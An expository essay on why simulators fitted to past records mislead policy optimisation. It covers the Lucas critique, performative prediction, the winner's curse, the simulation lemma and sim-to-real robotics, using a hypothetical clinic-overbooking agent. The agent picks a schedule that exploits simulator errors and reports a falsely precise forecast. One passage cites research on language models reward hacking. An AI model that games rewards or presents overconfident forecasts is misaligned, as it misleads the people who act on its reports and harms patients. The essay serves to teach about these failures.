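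A simulator's accuracy on past records is therefore evidence about seeing, even if its builders held those records back for testing. Running a perfect experiment inside the simulator does not remove this limitation. In *From Plausible to Causal*, Goyal, Chandrasekharan and colleagues (2026) point out that a researcher can run the same simulated online discussion with and without an intervention, which is impossible on a real platform. In their invented example, a bot replies to the first uncivil message in each discussion. Severe harassment develops in 30% of simulated discussions without the bot and 8% with it. This 22-point difference is a sound causal estimate for the simulated community. Goyal and colleagues call such estimates "simulator-conditional", because they apply to the real community only if the two simulated rates are close to the real ones.

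Bareinboim and colleagues stress that records are still often enough to draw causal conclusions when combined with partial knowledge of the mechanisms. In the case of the clinics' reminder calls, adjusting for risk group gave the right answer because risk was the only thing that had influenced both the staff's choices and attendance. The records could not show this, so somebody had to know it.

### The Lucas critique

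For overbooking, the missing knowledge is how patients respond to a new rule. Economists had the same problem in the 1970s. Their large statistical models of national economies forecast the next few quarters well, and they also used these models to compare policies. Robert Lucas argued in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976) that accurate forecasts were no evidence that those comparisons were right.

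The models had the form

yₜ₊₁ = F(yₜ, xₜ, θ, εₜ),

where y is the state of the economy, x is policy, ε is chance, and θ is a set of numbers describing how people and firms behave. Economists estimated θ from records, then changed x and kept θ fixed. But people had chosen that behaviour in the light of what they expected policy to be. If the rule that generates policy changes, their expectations change, and θ changes too. Lucas concluded that the comparisons were invalid "regardless of the performance of these models over the sample period".

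One of his examples concerns a tax credit that refunds part of the price of new equipment. Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson had estimated the effect of such credits by assuming that firms regard every tax change as permanent. Governments often make a credit temporary, however, precisely so that firms will buy sooner. In Lucas's model, the increase in the equipment firms want when the credit comes into force is proportional to

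1 + r + (q − p)(1 − δ).

Here r is the cost of capital, δ is the yearly depreciation rate, q is the chance that a credit not offered this year will be offered next year, and p is the chance that a current credit will continue. Lucas set r to 0.14 and δ to 0.15. If credits are very rare but permanent (q = 0, p = 1), the expression equals 0.29. If they are absent for five years on average and then last for one (q = 0.2, p = 0), it equals 1.31, about 4.5 times as much, because firms hurry to buy before the credit ends. Lucas expected the true ratio to be somewhat smaller, since he assumed that firms adjust fully within a year.

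His account of inflation shows how an error like this can hide behind a good fit. In simplified form, his equation for output is

y = a(Δp − π) + y*,

where Δp is inflation, π is the inflation that sellers expect, y* is normal output and a is a positive constant. Output exceeds its normal level only when inflation is higher than sellers expect, because they mistake part of a general rise in prices for stronger demand for their own goods. As long as π stays the same, the records fit equally well with an equation in which higher inflation always brings higher output. But if a government permanently raises inflation from 2% to 6%, sellers come to expect 6%, and output returns to normal.

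The clinics' 20% absence rate is the same kind of number as θ. It describes patients who expect to be seen roughly on time, so the fixed-absence simulator could forecast next month's absences very well under the current booking rule and still be wrong about overbooking.

### Predictions that change what they predict

People can also respond to a rule they know nothing about. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that charges an applicant a high interest rate because it predicts they are likely to default on a loan. The high rate then makes default more likely. A prediction is performative if acting on it changes the outcome it was meant to predict.

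In ordinary machine learning, the aim is to find model parameters φ with the smallest average error on a fixed distribution of cases. Perdomo and colleagues replace this with a distribution D(φ) that depends on the model in use. The quantity to minimise is then the performative risk,

PR(φ) = E[ℓ(Z; φ)], with Z drawn from D(φ),

where Z is a person's characteristics and outcome, and ℓ measures the model's error. In Pearl's terms, D(φ) is the result of doing: it is the distribution that follows when someone sets the model's parameters to φ. Records made before anybody used the model come from a different distribution.

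The coin-flip example from Perdomo and colleagues can be adapted to two groups of borrowers, here with exaggerated numbers. Before the bank uses any model, 70% of group A and 30% of group B default. The model predicts a default rate of 50% plus φ for group A and 50% minus φ for group B. Acting on the model raises defaults in group A by a fifth of φ and lowers them in group B by the same amount. A model fitted to the old records has a φ of 20 points, so it predicts 70% for group A, but once the bank acts on that prediction, 74% default. If the bank retrains the model to predict 74%, the rate rises to 74.8%. With further retraining, the prediction and the actual rate both approach 75%. Perdomo and colleagues call a model that predicts 75% here performatively stable, because retraining no longer changes it.

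The bank's latest data would match its predictions exactly, even though using the model has raised defaults in group A by five points. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) proves more generally that a predictor can shape outcomes while its predictions remain computationally indistinguishable from the true ones.

Yet another model has the smallest average error. It predicts a default rate of 83% for group A, of whom 77% then default. The exaggeration lowers the average error because it makes outcomes more extreme and so easier to predict. *Performative Prediction*, a later review of the field by Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), distinguishes two ways a model can do well, by learning existing patterns and by steering people towards different ones.

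Acting on a prediction can also make it false. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, covers both this case and self-fulfilling predictions. If the clinics call the patients who seem likely to miss their appointments, and the calls work, many of the predicted absences won't happen. An agent retrained on the resulting records might conclude that these patients are reliable and stop calling them.

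Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges if the error measure is smooth and strongly convex and people respond weakly enough to small changes in the model. If any of these conditions fails, retraining may never converge. They also assume that using the same model at two different times produces the same distribution of data. Patients who take months to learn how a new booking rule affects them would violate that assumption.

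### When more data makes a wrong answer look certain

A simulator can be wrong about a change even if nobody reacts to anything. Brynjarsdottir and O’Hagan (2014), in *Learning about Physical Parameters*, study model discrepancy, the difference between reality and a simulator's output. Their example is a simple machine that turns effort x into work y. The simulator is y = βx, where β is the machine's efficiency without friction. The true value of β is 0.65, but because of friction the real output is

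y = 0.65x / (1 + 0.05x).

*Inverting an Imperfect Model* (O'Hagan's slides, 2015) gives the following estimates for an analyst who ignores friction and fits β to noisy measurements taken at efforts between 0.1 and 4.

| Number of measurements | Estimate of β | Standard deviation | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.562 | 0.029 | 0.505 to 0.619 |
| 31 | 0.570 | 0.017 | 0.537 to 0.603 |
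| 91 | 0.571 | 0.012 | 0.547 to 0.595 |
| Unlimited | 0.565 | 0 | 0.565 |

The true value lies outside every interval, and more data only makes the analyst more confident in a wrong value. The estimate also depends on which effort levels the analyst measured. With unlimited measurements at efforts between 2 and 6, the estimate is 0.529.

Using the true β would not fix the simulator. At an effort of 6, the machine produces 3.0 units of work. The simulator predicts 3.4 with the estimated β of 0.565 and 3.9 with the true β of 0.65. The estimate gives a closer prediction here because its error partly makes up for the friction that the simulator leaves out.

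One remedy is to add a correction for the discrepancy, so that y = βx + δ(x) plus measurement noise, where δ is a flexible curve learned from the same data. Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan found that this predicts correctly within the range of the measurements. It does not determine β, because for any value of β some curve δ makes up the difference exactly. It also helps little outside the measured range, where there are no data to fit the curve. They recovered the true β only when they added realistic knowledge of the discrepancy. In O'Hagan's slides, this knowledge is that the machine loses nothing at zero effort and increasingly more as effort rises.

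The clinics could make the same mistake. Suppose the crowding simulator is correct, and staff booked 200 patients on half of all days and 205 on the other half. An analyst who assumes a fixed absence rate would estimate it at about 20.5%, with a margin of error of only about a tenth of a point after ten years of records. Yet the true rate at 250 bookings is 30%. A correction learned from those records might work well for 203 bookings but would be little use for 250.

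### Do small structural errors ruin forecasts?

The errors so far involve a whole missing mechanism, but smaller structural errors may matter too. In *Laplace’s Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices*, Frigg, Bradley and colleagues (2014) argue that a nonlinear model, in which effects are not simply proportional to causes, cannot be assumed to give almost the right answers just because its structure is almost right.

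Frigg and colleagues imagine a pond where r is the density of fish as a fraction of the maximum. A forecaster's model gives next week's density as 4r(1 − r), which differs from the true equation's result by at most 0.005 in a single week. They started both equations from the same 1,024 densities, all consistent with one observation of the pond, and compared the resulting distributions. The distributions overlapped fairly well after two and four weeks but hardly at all after eight, when the forecaster was giving high probabilities to densities that did not occur. The timing makes sense because small differences roughly double each week in this equation, and 0.005 doubled seven times is 0.64.

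Small errors in the starting point can also grow like this, which is known as the butterfly effect. Forecasters deal with it by running a model from many starting points and reporting probabilities. Frigg and colleagues argue that errors in the equations, which lead to what they call the hawkmoth effect, have no comparable remedy. They conclude that even the slightest such error compromises a nonlinear model's ability to give probabilities fit for decisions.

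Nabergall, Navas and Winsberg (2017), in *An Antidote for Hawkmoths*, accept that small differences between models can lead to very different predictions. About a week before Hurricane Sandy in 2012, for example, a European weather model predicted very accurately that it would hit New York, while a similar American model predicted that it would head out to sea. But they report that climate modellers can usually make small changes to a model without large changes in its results. They also dispute the mathematics behind the claim that nonlinear models have this problem in general. The butterfly effect, as usually understood, concerns almost all nearby starting points. "Almost all" has a standard definition for starting points, but no similarly natural one for nearby equations. They therefore want the evidence judged case by case, and reject the idea that everyone who uses a nonlinear model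 must first prove that it is immune to the problem.

Frigg and Smith (2022) reply in *An ineffective antidote for hawkmoths* that these criticisms fail. They make their claim about structurally unstable models, roughly those in which slight changes to the equations can change the overall pattern of behaviour.

Judging case by case seems right for most sociotechnical systems. The fish example depends on chaos, whereas Tuesday's absences at a clinic probably have little effect on Wednesday's, so a small error there should stay small. But judging a case requires evidence about it, and for a policy that nobody has tried, there is no evidence of how the real system responds.

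### What it takes to predict a change

People do correctly predict the effects of things nobody has done before. Bareinboim and colleagues note that when the mechanisms are known, as in Newtonian mechanics, one can compute the effect of any intervention by simulating it. The arguments above are reasons not to trust a simulator just because it fits the past, but they don't apply to one that correctly represents why people act, or one fitted to the results of experiments.

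Lucas proposed modelling why people act. In his example, households spend according to the income they expect over the long run. If a government announces a permanent supplement to everyone's income, they raise their spending by the full amount at once. An equation fitted to past incomes would instead predict a gradual rise. Lucas thought economists could forecast the effects of a stable rule that the public understood, but not those of improvised or secret measures. *Rational Expectations and Policy Evaluation in Macroeconometric Models* applied the idea to versions of two existing models of the US economy, letting expectations adjust to each simulated policy for money supply growth. Some forecasts from behavioural economic models have since come true.

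Businesses face the same problem when deciding how much stock to order. In *Exploration & Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator*, Parikh, Levin-Konigsberg and colleagues (2026) describe a shop that keeps placing the same order and selling out. The shop learns that customers bought everything, but not whether they would have bought more. A simulator that estimates the result of each order size separately can't estimate results for sizes the shop has never ordered. A model of customer demand can, if its assumptions are right.

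For the clinics, such a model might have patients weigh the expected wait against how much they need a doctor. It could predict that absences would not rise if the clinics overbooked but also hired enough doctors to keep waits short. A fitted rule of 0.4 points of absence per point of overbooking would miss this. But whoever builds the model has to know that long waits cause absences, and how strongly. The model also has to include everything people form expectations about. In *Counterfactuals, Forecasts, and Choice-Theoretic Modelling of Policy*, Grossman cites work showing that the method of Lucas and his fellow economist Thomas Sargent is open to Lucas's own criticism. Grossman responds by also modelling how the government chooses its policy.

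Experiments need less theory, but they have to change the same thing the policy would. Suppose the clinics test 10% overbooking, or 220 patients. The fixed-absence simulator predicts that 20% will stay away, and the crowding simulator predicts 24%. If patients reacted immediately, about eight overbooked days and eight ordinary ones would give an 80% chance of detecting that difference. But patients react to what they have come to expect, and if the clinics overbooked on randomly chosen days, patients could not tell in advance which days would be crowded. Absences might then be the same on both kinds of day, even if the longer average wait was driving people away. A better experiment would overbook at some clinics and not at others, for long enough that patients learn what to expect.

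Even a well-run experiment at 220 bookings doesn't measure how absence changes between 220 and 250. The crowding simulator assumes that each further point of overbooking adds another 0.4 points of absence. The true increase could be much steeper if patients tolerate a wait of twenty minutes but walk out after forty. The clinics could find out by also testing 235 and 250 bookings. Otherwise they need independent evidence of how patients respond to longer waits. A simulator fitted to the experiment can still become outdated if the system changes afterwards.

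## How does searching for the best policy turn simulator errors into harm?

Suppose the clinics' agent tries 100 appointment schedules in a simulator, and in reality all of them would give the same 80% attendance as the present schedule. The simulator's errors are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. The largest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is, on average, 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the best-looking schedule will seem about 5 points better than the present one. The agent predicts that attendance will rise to 85%, but it stays at 80% if the clinics adopt the schedule.

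Running more simulations reduces chance error but does not correct the simulator's 5-point error. Attendance on a single simulated day of 200 appointments varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 2.8 points. If the agent simulates each schedule 10,000 times, the chance error in the average shrinks to about 0.03 points, and the agent can report 85% with a margin of ±0.06 points. But the 5-point error is the same in every run, so the reported figure differs from the true one by about ninety times the stated margin.

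Economists call this the winner's curse, after auctions in which the highest bidder has often overestimated the prize the most. It can happen even if no single estimate is biased. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) derives it from Jensen's inequality, which implies here that the highest of several estimates is, on average, at least as high as the true value of the best option. The effect grows as the agent tries more candidates.

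| Schedules tried, none better than the present one | Average apparent gain of the winner |
|---|---|
| 3 | 1.7 points |
| 10 | 3.1 points |
| 100 | 5.0 points |
| 1,000 | 6.5 points |
| 10,000 | 7.7 points |

The problem is smaller when the options really differ in value. Smith and Winkler (2007), in a correction to *The Optimizer's Curse*, consider a choice among three options. If all three are equally good, the true value of the chosen one falls short of its estimate by an average of 0.85 standard deviations of the estimation error. If their true values are one standard deviation apart, the average shortfall is 0.54 and the decision-maker picks the best option 73% of the time. At two standard deviations apart, the figures are 0.21 and 92%. Smith and Winkler had first published 0.22 instead of 0.54 because of an error in their simulation.

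### How errors add up over many steps

Each schedule above had a single error, but when a policy acts repeatedly, an error at one step can change everything that follows. The simulation lemma bounds the gap between a policy's value in the simulator and its value in reality. The value is the sum of all future rewards, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γᵗ, where γ is a discount factor below 1. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ is 0.95, the largest possible value is 1 / (1 − 0.95) = 20.

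Let ε be the simulator's error in total variation, meaning the share of probability it puts on the wrong next states. When the rewards themselves are right, the classic form of the lemma, as Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, state it, is equivalent to

|V − V̂| ≤ γε / (1 − γ)²,

where V is the policy's real value and V̂ its simulated value. With ε = 0.01, the simulated value may be off by 0.95 × 0.01 / 0.0025 = 3.8 out of 20.

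At any step, the simulator assigns at most 1% of the probability to the wrong states. Being in the wrong state can change the later rewards by at most 20 in total, so one step's error changes the expected total by at most 0.01 × 20 = 0.2, or 0.19 after one step of discounting. Over all future steps, again with discounting, these errors add up to at most 20 × 0.19 = 3.8.

Lobel and Parr show that this overstates the worst case, because it keeps counting errors on paths that have already gone wrong. After t steps, the simulated and real distributions over states still share at least 0.99ᵗ of their probability. Taking this into account lowers the bound to 3.2, and a system with two states reaches it exactly. In a clinic version of their example, a registered patient brings a reward of 1 each month and a patient who has left brings 0. The simulator assumes that nobody leaves, but 1% leave for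 good each month, so the simulated value is 20 and the real value is 16.8. With the same 1% error but a discount factor of 0.99, which gives more weight to the distant future, the real value is about half the simulated one.

The simulator may underestimate the best policy's value by up to 3.2 and overestimate another's by the same amount. An agent that picks the policy with the highest simulated value could therefore end up as much as 6.4 below the best policy, twice the maximum error for a single policy.

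The lemma also uses the simulator's largest error in any state, so an error of 1% means at most 1% in every state. Tests on past records measure only the average error in the states that the old policy led to. In *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026) prove a version that instead uses the average error over the states the new policy visits. A simulator might be right in 99% of recorded situations and badly wrong in the rest. If the new policy spends most of its time in that last 1%, the simulator will be badly wrong most of the time, despite its accuracy on the records.

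### Why the search leads to the simulator's mistakes

Optimisers tend to find policies that the simulator overrates, because they favour whatever scores well, and a policy can score well through simulator error as well as merit. Errors that lower a policy's score do little harm to the estimate, since the optimiser discards that policy. *Revealing the Challenges of Sim-to-Real Transfer in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Lin and Sun, 2025) describes methods that plan with an explicit model as particularly sensitive to the gap between simulation and reality, partly because they overfit the simulator's dynamics.

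Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, show that a model can pass the usual tests and still lead to a very bad decision. In a version of their example, a treatment can have any intensity from 0 to 100%. Its benefit rises steadily from 0 to 100 points as the intensity goes up to 99%, then drops to 0 at full intensity. An analyst has unlimited data from randomly assigned intensities and fits a straight line through the origin. The line's typical error is only about 6 points, but it predicts a benefit of 99.5 at full intensity. The optimiser therefore chooses full intensity, and the patients get no benefit. A second line fitted to separate data would be the same, so comparing the two would not reveal the problem.

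A more flexible model may not solve this. Such models need regularisation, which keeps their estimates small or simple where data are scarce. Suppose refugees can go to city A or city B, and education raises their chance of finding a job equally in both. Nearly all past refugees went to B, so the records show that education matters there but give little evidence about A. Ridge regression, a common form of regularisation, then attributes half of the effect to education in general and half to education in B. The model still predicts correctly for B, but it understates how much a lack of education hurts in A. It therefore recommends sending less educated people to A and predicts a gain that does not exist. Bastani and colleagues prove that this false gain can persist while the model's average error goes to zero, and that models trained on fresh samples reproduce it.

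### A dispute over placing refugees

The example comes from a real controversy. Resettlement agencies assign many refugees to cities, and researchers have proposed basing those assignments on predictions of where each refugee would find work. Published estimates of the resulting rise in employment ranged from 22% to 75%, and they were calculated with the same predictive models.

Bastani and colleagues built an artificial version of the problem with 43 locations, 33,000 past refugees to learn from and 1,000 new ones to place. A person's chance of finding a job depended on the person and on the location, but no location suited some people better than others. Every location had a fixed number of places, so no assignment could therefore raise expected employment. The standard method nevertheless estimated gains of around 60%. Importance weighting on held-out outcomes was right on average but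 too noisy to rule out these gains. The researchers also reviewed 55 *Management Science* papers that optimised a decision with an estimated model and reported an improvement. All but two measured the improvement with a model, and 35 used the same model they had optimised against.

Bastani and colleagues acknowledge that some predicted gains can be real even when many are false. In *Robustness of Refugee-Matching Gains to Off-Policy Evaluation Choices*, Bansak, Paulson and colleagues (2026) rechecked one of the original estimates against real placements, which had been close to random. Employment had been 33.7%, and the original model had predicted a gain of 13.2 percentage points. Importance weighting gave a gain of 14.2 points, and a doubly robust estimator gave 9.6. Bansak and colleagues conclude that the winner's curse did not produce the original estimate. They suggest that their models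 pulled predictions towards the average, which would understate the outcomes of the best matches and offset the curse.

This is good evidence that much of the gain was real, but its size is very uncertain. The 95% interval was −0.4 to 28.8 points for importance weighting and −4.5 to 23.6 for the doubly robust estimate, although most variations of the analysis gave intervals above zero. A randomised trial would give stronger evidence. Stanford reports that Switzerland has been testing the matching tool in a large one since 2020, in which about half of the participating asylum seekers receive a recommendation meant to maximise their chance of having work after three years.

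### Training the simulator against the policies that would exploit it

Dann and colleagues try to repair the simulator itself. They argue that a simulator should predict the value of every relevant policy, even if it predicts other things less well, and they express this as a game:

min over M̂, max over π, of |V_π(M) − V_π(M̂)|.

Here M is the real system, M̂ is the simulator, and V_π is the value of policy π. One player looks for the policy whose simulated value differs most from its real value, and the other adjusts the simulator to minimize that gap.

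Searching all policies for the largest gap in value would be very hard. Dann and colleagues use what they call a duality result to replace this search with a standard reinforcement learning problem. The learner acts in the real system, but its reward at each step is the size of the simulator's prediction error there, so it learns to go where the simulator is most wrong. By the theorem, the largest gap is at most a constant times the best total reward in this new problem. Because this is an upper bound, the policy that collects the most error is a useful guide to exploitable mistakes but may not have the largest gap. The researchers then collect data where the errors are large, retrain the simulator and repeat.

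The method was tested on five control tasks, such as swinging a pendulum and making a simulated robot hop. The initial training data contained few examples of the most sensitive moments, such as when a foot hits the ground. At those moments, the method reduced prediction error by a factor of 1.55 to 2.20 compared with ordinary training. Average error also fell in four tasks, but it rose by more than a third for the pendulum, where the simulator became more accurate at the sensitive moments and less accurate at others. Some of the improvement must come from the data, because the ordinary simulator learned only from the initial sample, while the new method could collect more where it was needed.

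A second experiment was fairer in this respect and gave both methods a million steps of interaction. The researchers then trained new policies entirely inside each learned simulator. The policies trained with the new method came close to the best possible result on all four tasks, while those trained with the conventional method failed on three.

In every test, the "real" environment was a physics program, and no task involved people who change their behaviour. The method also needs permission to act in the real system. Trying actions where the simulator is most wrong harms no one when the system is a hopping robot in software, but for the clinics it would mean deliberately trying the schedules whose effects on patients are least predictable.

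### From a missing cause to patients without care

Suppose the clinics use the fixed-absence simulator, but the crowding simulator is correct. The modeller left out the effect of long waits because the clinics never recorded waiting times. Receptionists hear patients complain about waiting, so the modeller would have discovered the omission by talking to them before anyone ran a simulation.

The simulator then passes its accuracy test, because staff seldom overbooked and waits hardly varied. A better test would have used data from a month when waits were long for some other reason, such as a doctor's illness. If absences rose afterwards, the fixed 20% absence rate was wrong.

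Next, the agent searches 10,000 schedules for the one that fills the most slots. This simulator doesn't penalise overbooking until the slots are full, so schedules that overbook score higher, and the winning schedule books 250 patients for 200 slots. A comparison with the records would have shown that nobody had ever booked more than 205, and that most of the predicted gain therefore came from booking levels the clinics had never tried.

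The agent runs the winning schedule 10,000 times and reports average daily attendance between 199.9 and 200.1. The manager takes the narrow interval as a sign that the forecast is reliable and approves the schedule, along with automatic updates. One more run with the crowding simulator's assumption would have lowered the forecast to 175.

All the clinics switch on the same Monday. For the first few weeks the forecast looks very accurate, because patients have not yet learned to expect long waits and 200 attend each day. But the waits are already longer, and anyone measuring them would have seen this on the first day. As patients learn to expect the waits, absences climb to 30% and attendance falls to 175. If some clinics had stayed on the old schedule, comparing them with the others would have shown that the new schedule caused the drop, not the season or a wave of flu.

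The agent now raises the absence rate in its simulator to 30%, still treats the rate as fixed, and calculates that 286 bookings will fill the 200 slots. When 286 bookings also fail to fill the slots, it repeats the calculation.

| Patients booked | Absence rate in the simulator | Predicted attendance | Actual attendance | Patients who miss care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 (old schedule) | 20% | 160 | 160 | 40 |
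| 250 | 20% | 200 | 175 | 75 |
| 286 | 30% | 200 | 180 | 106 |
| 318 | 37% | 200 | 179 | 139 |

The first change has a mixed result. The clinics see 15 more patients a day, so a manager who looks only at total attendance would call it a success. The last change brings in no extra patients, and 33 more people miss their care each day. By then the clinics see only 56% of patients with an appointment, compared with 80% at the start. A simple stopping rule would have prevented the later rounds. With 250 bookings, daily attendance should vary by about 6 patients around the forecast. A shortfall of 25 is about four times that variation, which is a good reason to suspend automatic changes.

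### Penalties for uncertainty

A common remedy is to make the agent pessimistic about situations the simulator knows little about. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the general form,

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λ u(s, a),

where r is the simulated reward for action a in state s, u is a measure of the model's uncertainty and λ sets the strength of the penalty. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) interprets such penalties as a soft version of planning for the worst case among the models that the data allow.

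The usual measure of uncertainty is disagreement within an ensemble, a group of models trained on the same task from different starting points or resampled data. The models tend to disagree more where records are scarce. *Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a method that stops a simulated run when the models disagree too much. When the researchers removed this safeguard, the policy did worse than the baseline it was supposed to improve on, which they take as confirmation that the policy was exploiting errors in the model.

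Choosing the penalty's strength is difficult. If a schedule looks 5 points better and the models disagree by 3 points, the schedule still wins by 2 points with a penalty weight of λ = 1, but loses by 1 with λ = 2. *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the penalty needs careful tuning and may restrict exploration once the agent starts acting for real. *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* (2026) adds that inaccurate measures of uncertainty often make the resulting policies worse. Pessimism in training also does not ensure caution later. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) studied language models and found that more conservative training on fixed data could increase reward hacking, or scoring well in unintended ways, when the models continued learning from new interactions.

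The more serious failure occurs when all the models omit the same cause. If the clinics train five models that all treat absence as independent of waiting, their predictions will differ by a few tenths of a point at 250 bookings. The penalty will be about that size, while the real error is 10 points. Flexible models that take the number of bookings as an input might disagree widely at 250, since no records constrain them there, and the penalty would then work. The models have to differ in what they assume about causes, and resampling the same records does not create that difference.

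### A second simulator

The agent could also search in one simulator and check the winner in another not used in the search. If the two simulators' errors are unrelated, this removes the winner's curse. The schedule that looked 5 points better in the first simulator will have an average gain of zero in the second. But if the errors have a correlation of 0.8, because the teams that built the simulators used the same records and similar assumptions, the schedule will still look about 4 points better in the second. Two simulators that both omit waiting times would give almost the same results for 250 bookings.

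Bastani and colleagues tested a weaker version of this idea by evaluating the chosen placements with models trained on resampled data. With honest random forests, most of the false gain disappeared. With boosted decision trees it shrank but was still large, and with a regularised logistic regression the new models showed at least as much false gain as the original. The researchers warn against concluding that forests are safe, because forests also gave large errors in other set-ups.

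### Correcting for the number of candidates

If the agent has tried 100 schedules and knows that the errors have a standard deviation of 2 points, it can subtract the 5 points that luck alone would produce. A related method, shrinkage, pulls every estimate towards the average. If the standard deviation is 1 point for the schedules' true gains and 2 points for the errors, the right factor is 1² / (1² + 2²), or one fifth, and an apparent gain of 5 points becomes 1. Shrinkage does not require counting the candidates, which helps when an agent keeps adjusting its best schedule and so never has a clear list of them.

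Both corrections require an estimate of the simulator's error, which has to come from comparing past predictions with real results, not from repeated simulation. They also assume that predictions are as likely to be too low as too high. Bastani and colleagues point out that this is reasonable when an experimenter compares a few treatments by giving each to a random group, since the group averages are unbiased, but not when a model predicts the best treatment for each individual. In the clinics, a simulator that ignores waiting times overstates attendance for every heavily overbooked schedule, and neither correction would remove that error.

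*Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) proposes searching for policies that have a high expected value and are also likely to show a statistically significant improvement when tested by importance weighting on held-out real outcomes. This gives up some predicted gain to make the improvement easier to verify. The clinics' records contain no day with 250 bookings, so they could not have confirmed that the harmful schedule was an improvement. An agent restricted to confirmable improvements would have had to either not adopt the schedule or ask for an experiment.

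## What has robotics learned about moving from simulation to reality?

Robotics offers the best evidence on how simulated results compare with real ones, because researchers can run the same policy in a simulator and on a physical robot and count the successes in each. The difference is the sim-to-real gap. Da, Turnau and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Sim-to-Real Methods in RL*, define it in a form equivalent to

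G(π) = V̂(π) − V(π),

where V̂(π) is the policy's value in the simulator and V(π) is its value in reality, both measured in the same way. A robot that succeeds in 84% of simulated attempts and 64% of real ones has a gap of 20 percentage points. For the clinics' schedule of 250 bookings, the fixed-absence simulator predicts that 200 patients will attend and 175 do, so the gap is 25 patients a day.

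### Where the gap comes from

Da and colleagues trace the gap to four parts of a decision problem. The examples below are illustrations.

| Gap | Robot | Clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Observation: the policy receives different information | A real depth camera returns nothing from a shiny surface, but the simulated one always gives a reading | Every phone number in the simulator is current, but many in the real records are old |
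| Action: the same command leads to a different action | A real motor responds late | The agent orders 40 reminder calls, but busy receptionists make only 25 |
| Transition: the same action has a different result | A real drawer resists the pull more than the simulated one | Long waits drive real patients away, but not simulated ones |
| Reward: the simulator measures success differently | The simulator counts a part as inserted at the right depth, although it would fall out of a real fixture | The simulator counts patients who arrive, including those who leave before seeing a doctor |

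*Physical AI* (2026), a monograph from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, adds that a robot may also meet objects or starting positions that its training did not cover. It advises engineers to identify the kind of gap before changing anything, since each needs a different remedy. In its example, robots open drawers in office kitchens, but at one site the drawers stall despite a correct grip. Engineers rebuild the scene in simulation, where the robot makes the same approach and the drawer opens easily. The fault is probably in the simulated drawer, not in the robot's vision or grip. When the engineers pull the real drawer with a force-measuring gripper, they find a soft-close damper that the simulator lacks.

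### Remedies and their assumptions

Once the engineers have added a damper to the simulator, they have to find out how strong it is. Setting a simulator's parameters from measurements of the real system is called system identification. In its Bayesian form,

p(ξ | D) ∝ p(D | ξ) p(ξ),

where ξ stands for the parameters and D for the measurements. The term p(ξ) expresses what the engineers believed beforehand, for example from a data sheet, and p(D | ξ) is higher the better a simulator with those parameters reproduces the measurements.

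System identification assumes that the simulator has the right structure. *Physical AI* points out that no parameter value can fix a model that leaves out the twisting of a cable. The measurements also have to be informative. Engineers learn little about friction from a grip that never slips, so they push objects, lift loads and reverse the motors quickly. The clinics' records have the same problem, because waits hardly varied while staff kept to about 200 bookings.

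Domain randomisation deals with the uncertainty that remains after measurement. Engineers train one policy across many versions of the simulator, each with different masses, friction or lighting, and look for the policy with the best average result:

max over π of E[V̂(π; ξ)], with ξ drawn from a chosen distribution.

Domain randomisation makes a policy depend less on any one version of the simulation being right. *Developing AI Agents with Simulated Data* (Liu and David, 2026) describes a harsher related method, in which a second program learns to disturb the policy during training. OpenAI trained a robot hand to turn a Rubik's cube using an automatic version of domain randomisation, which varied the simulation's settings over wider ranges as the policy improved. According to *Physical AI*, in ten trials the real hand solved cubes that needed 15 face rotations six times and the hardest cubes,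 which needed 26, twice.

The main assumption is that reality lies within the range of simulators tried. Suppose the clinics' agent trains on a thousand simulators with fixed absence rates between 15% and 25%. With 250 bookings, they predict that between 187.5 and 212.5 patients will attend on average. The true figure is 175, so all thousand overestimate attendance. If the agent instead varies how strongly absence responds to overbooking, from 0 to 0.6 points per point, the predictions range from 162.5 to 200, which includes the true figure. But somebody has to suspect that crowding affects absence before they can randomise the effect. Making every range very wide tends to produce overcautious policies.

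A third remedy is to learn a correction from real data. *Physical AI* describes ASAP, a method for humanoid robots. ASAP first runs a simulator-trained policy on the real robot and records the movements. A neural network then learns what to add to each simulated action so that the simulated robot moves as the real one did, and the policy trains further in the corrected simulator. On a real humanoid, this gave more accurate agile movements than system identification or domain randomisation. The method assumes that the correction still holds for movements outside the recordings. The correction can also match the recordings for the wrong reason, for example by compensating for a badly calibrated sensor, so engineers need to test it at other speeds and loads.

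Policies can also adapt after deployment. For example, an adaptive walking policy can infer from the robot's recent movements that it is carrying a heavy load and adjust its steps. This works only if training included such changes, feedback arrives quickly and early mistakes do little damage. The clinics' agent also adapted, but it kept adjusting the absence rate when the real problem was the waits.

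These remedies work well for some tasks. *Physical AI* reports that legged robots trained entirely in simulation, with randomised physics and learned models of their motors, now routinely walk in the real world without further training. Handling objects is harder and typically requires some real-world data, because contact, deformation and vision differ between simulation and reality.

### Running the same policies in both worlds

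To measure how useful a simulator is, researchers run several policies both in it and on a real robot, then compare the results. The Pearson correlation measures how closely the simulated and real success rates follow a straight line, and the Spearman correlation compares only the rankings. Both can be high even when the simulated and real success rates differ. A third measure, the mean maximum rank violation, gives more weight to ranking errors between policies whose real success rates are further apart. For each policy, researchers find the largest difference in real success rate between it and any policy that the simulator wrongly ranks above or below it, then average these differences. If three policies really succeed 60%, 50% and 20% of the time and the simulator swaps the first two, the result is (10 + 10 + 0) / 3, or about 7 percentage points.

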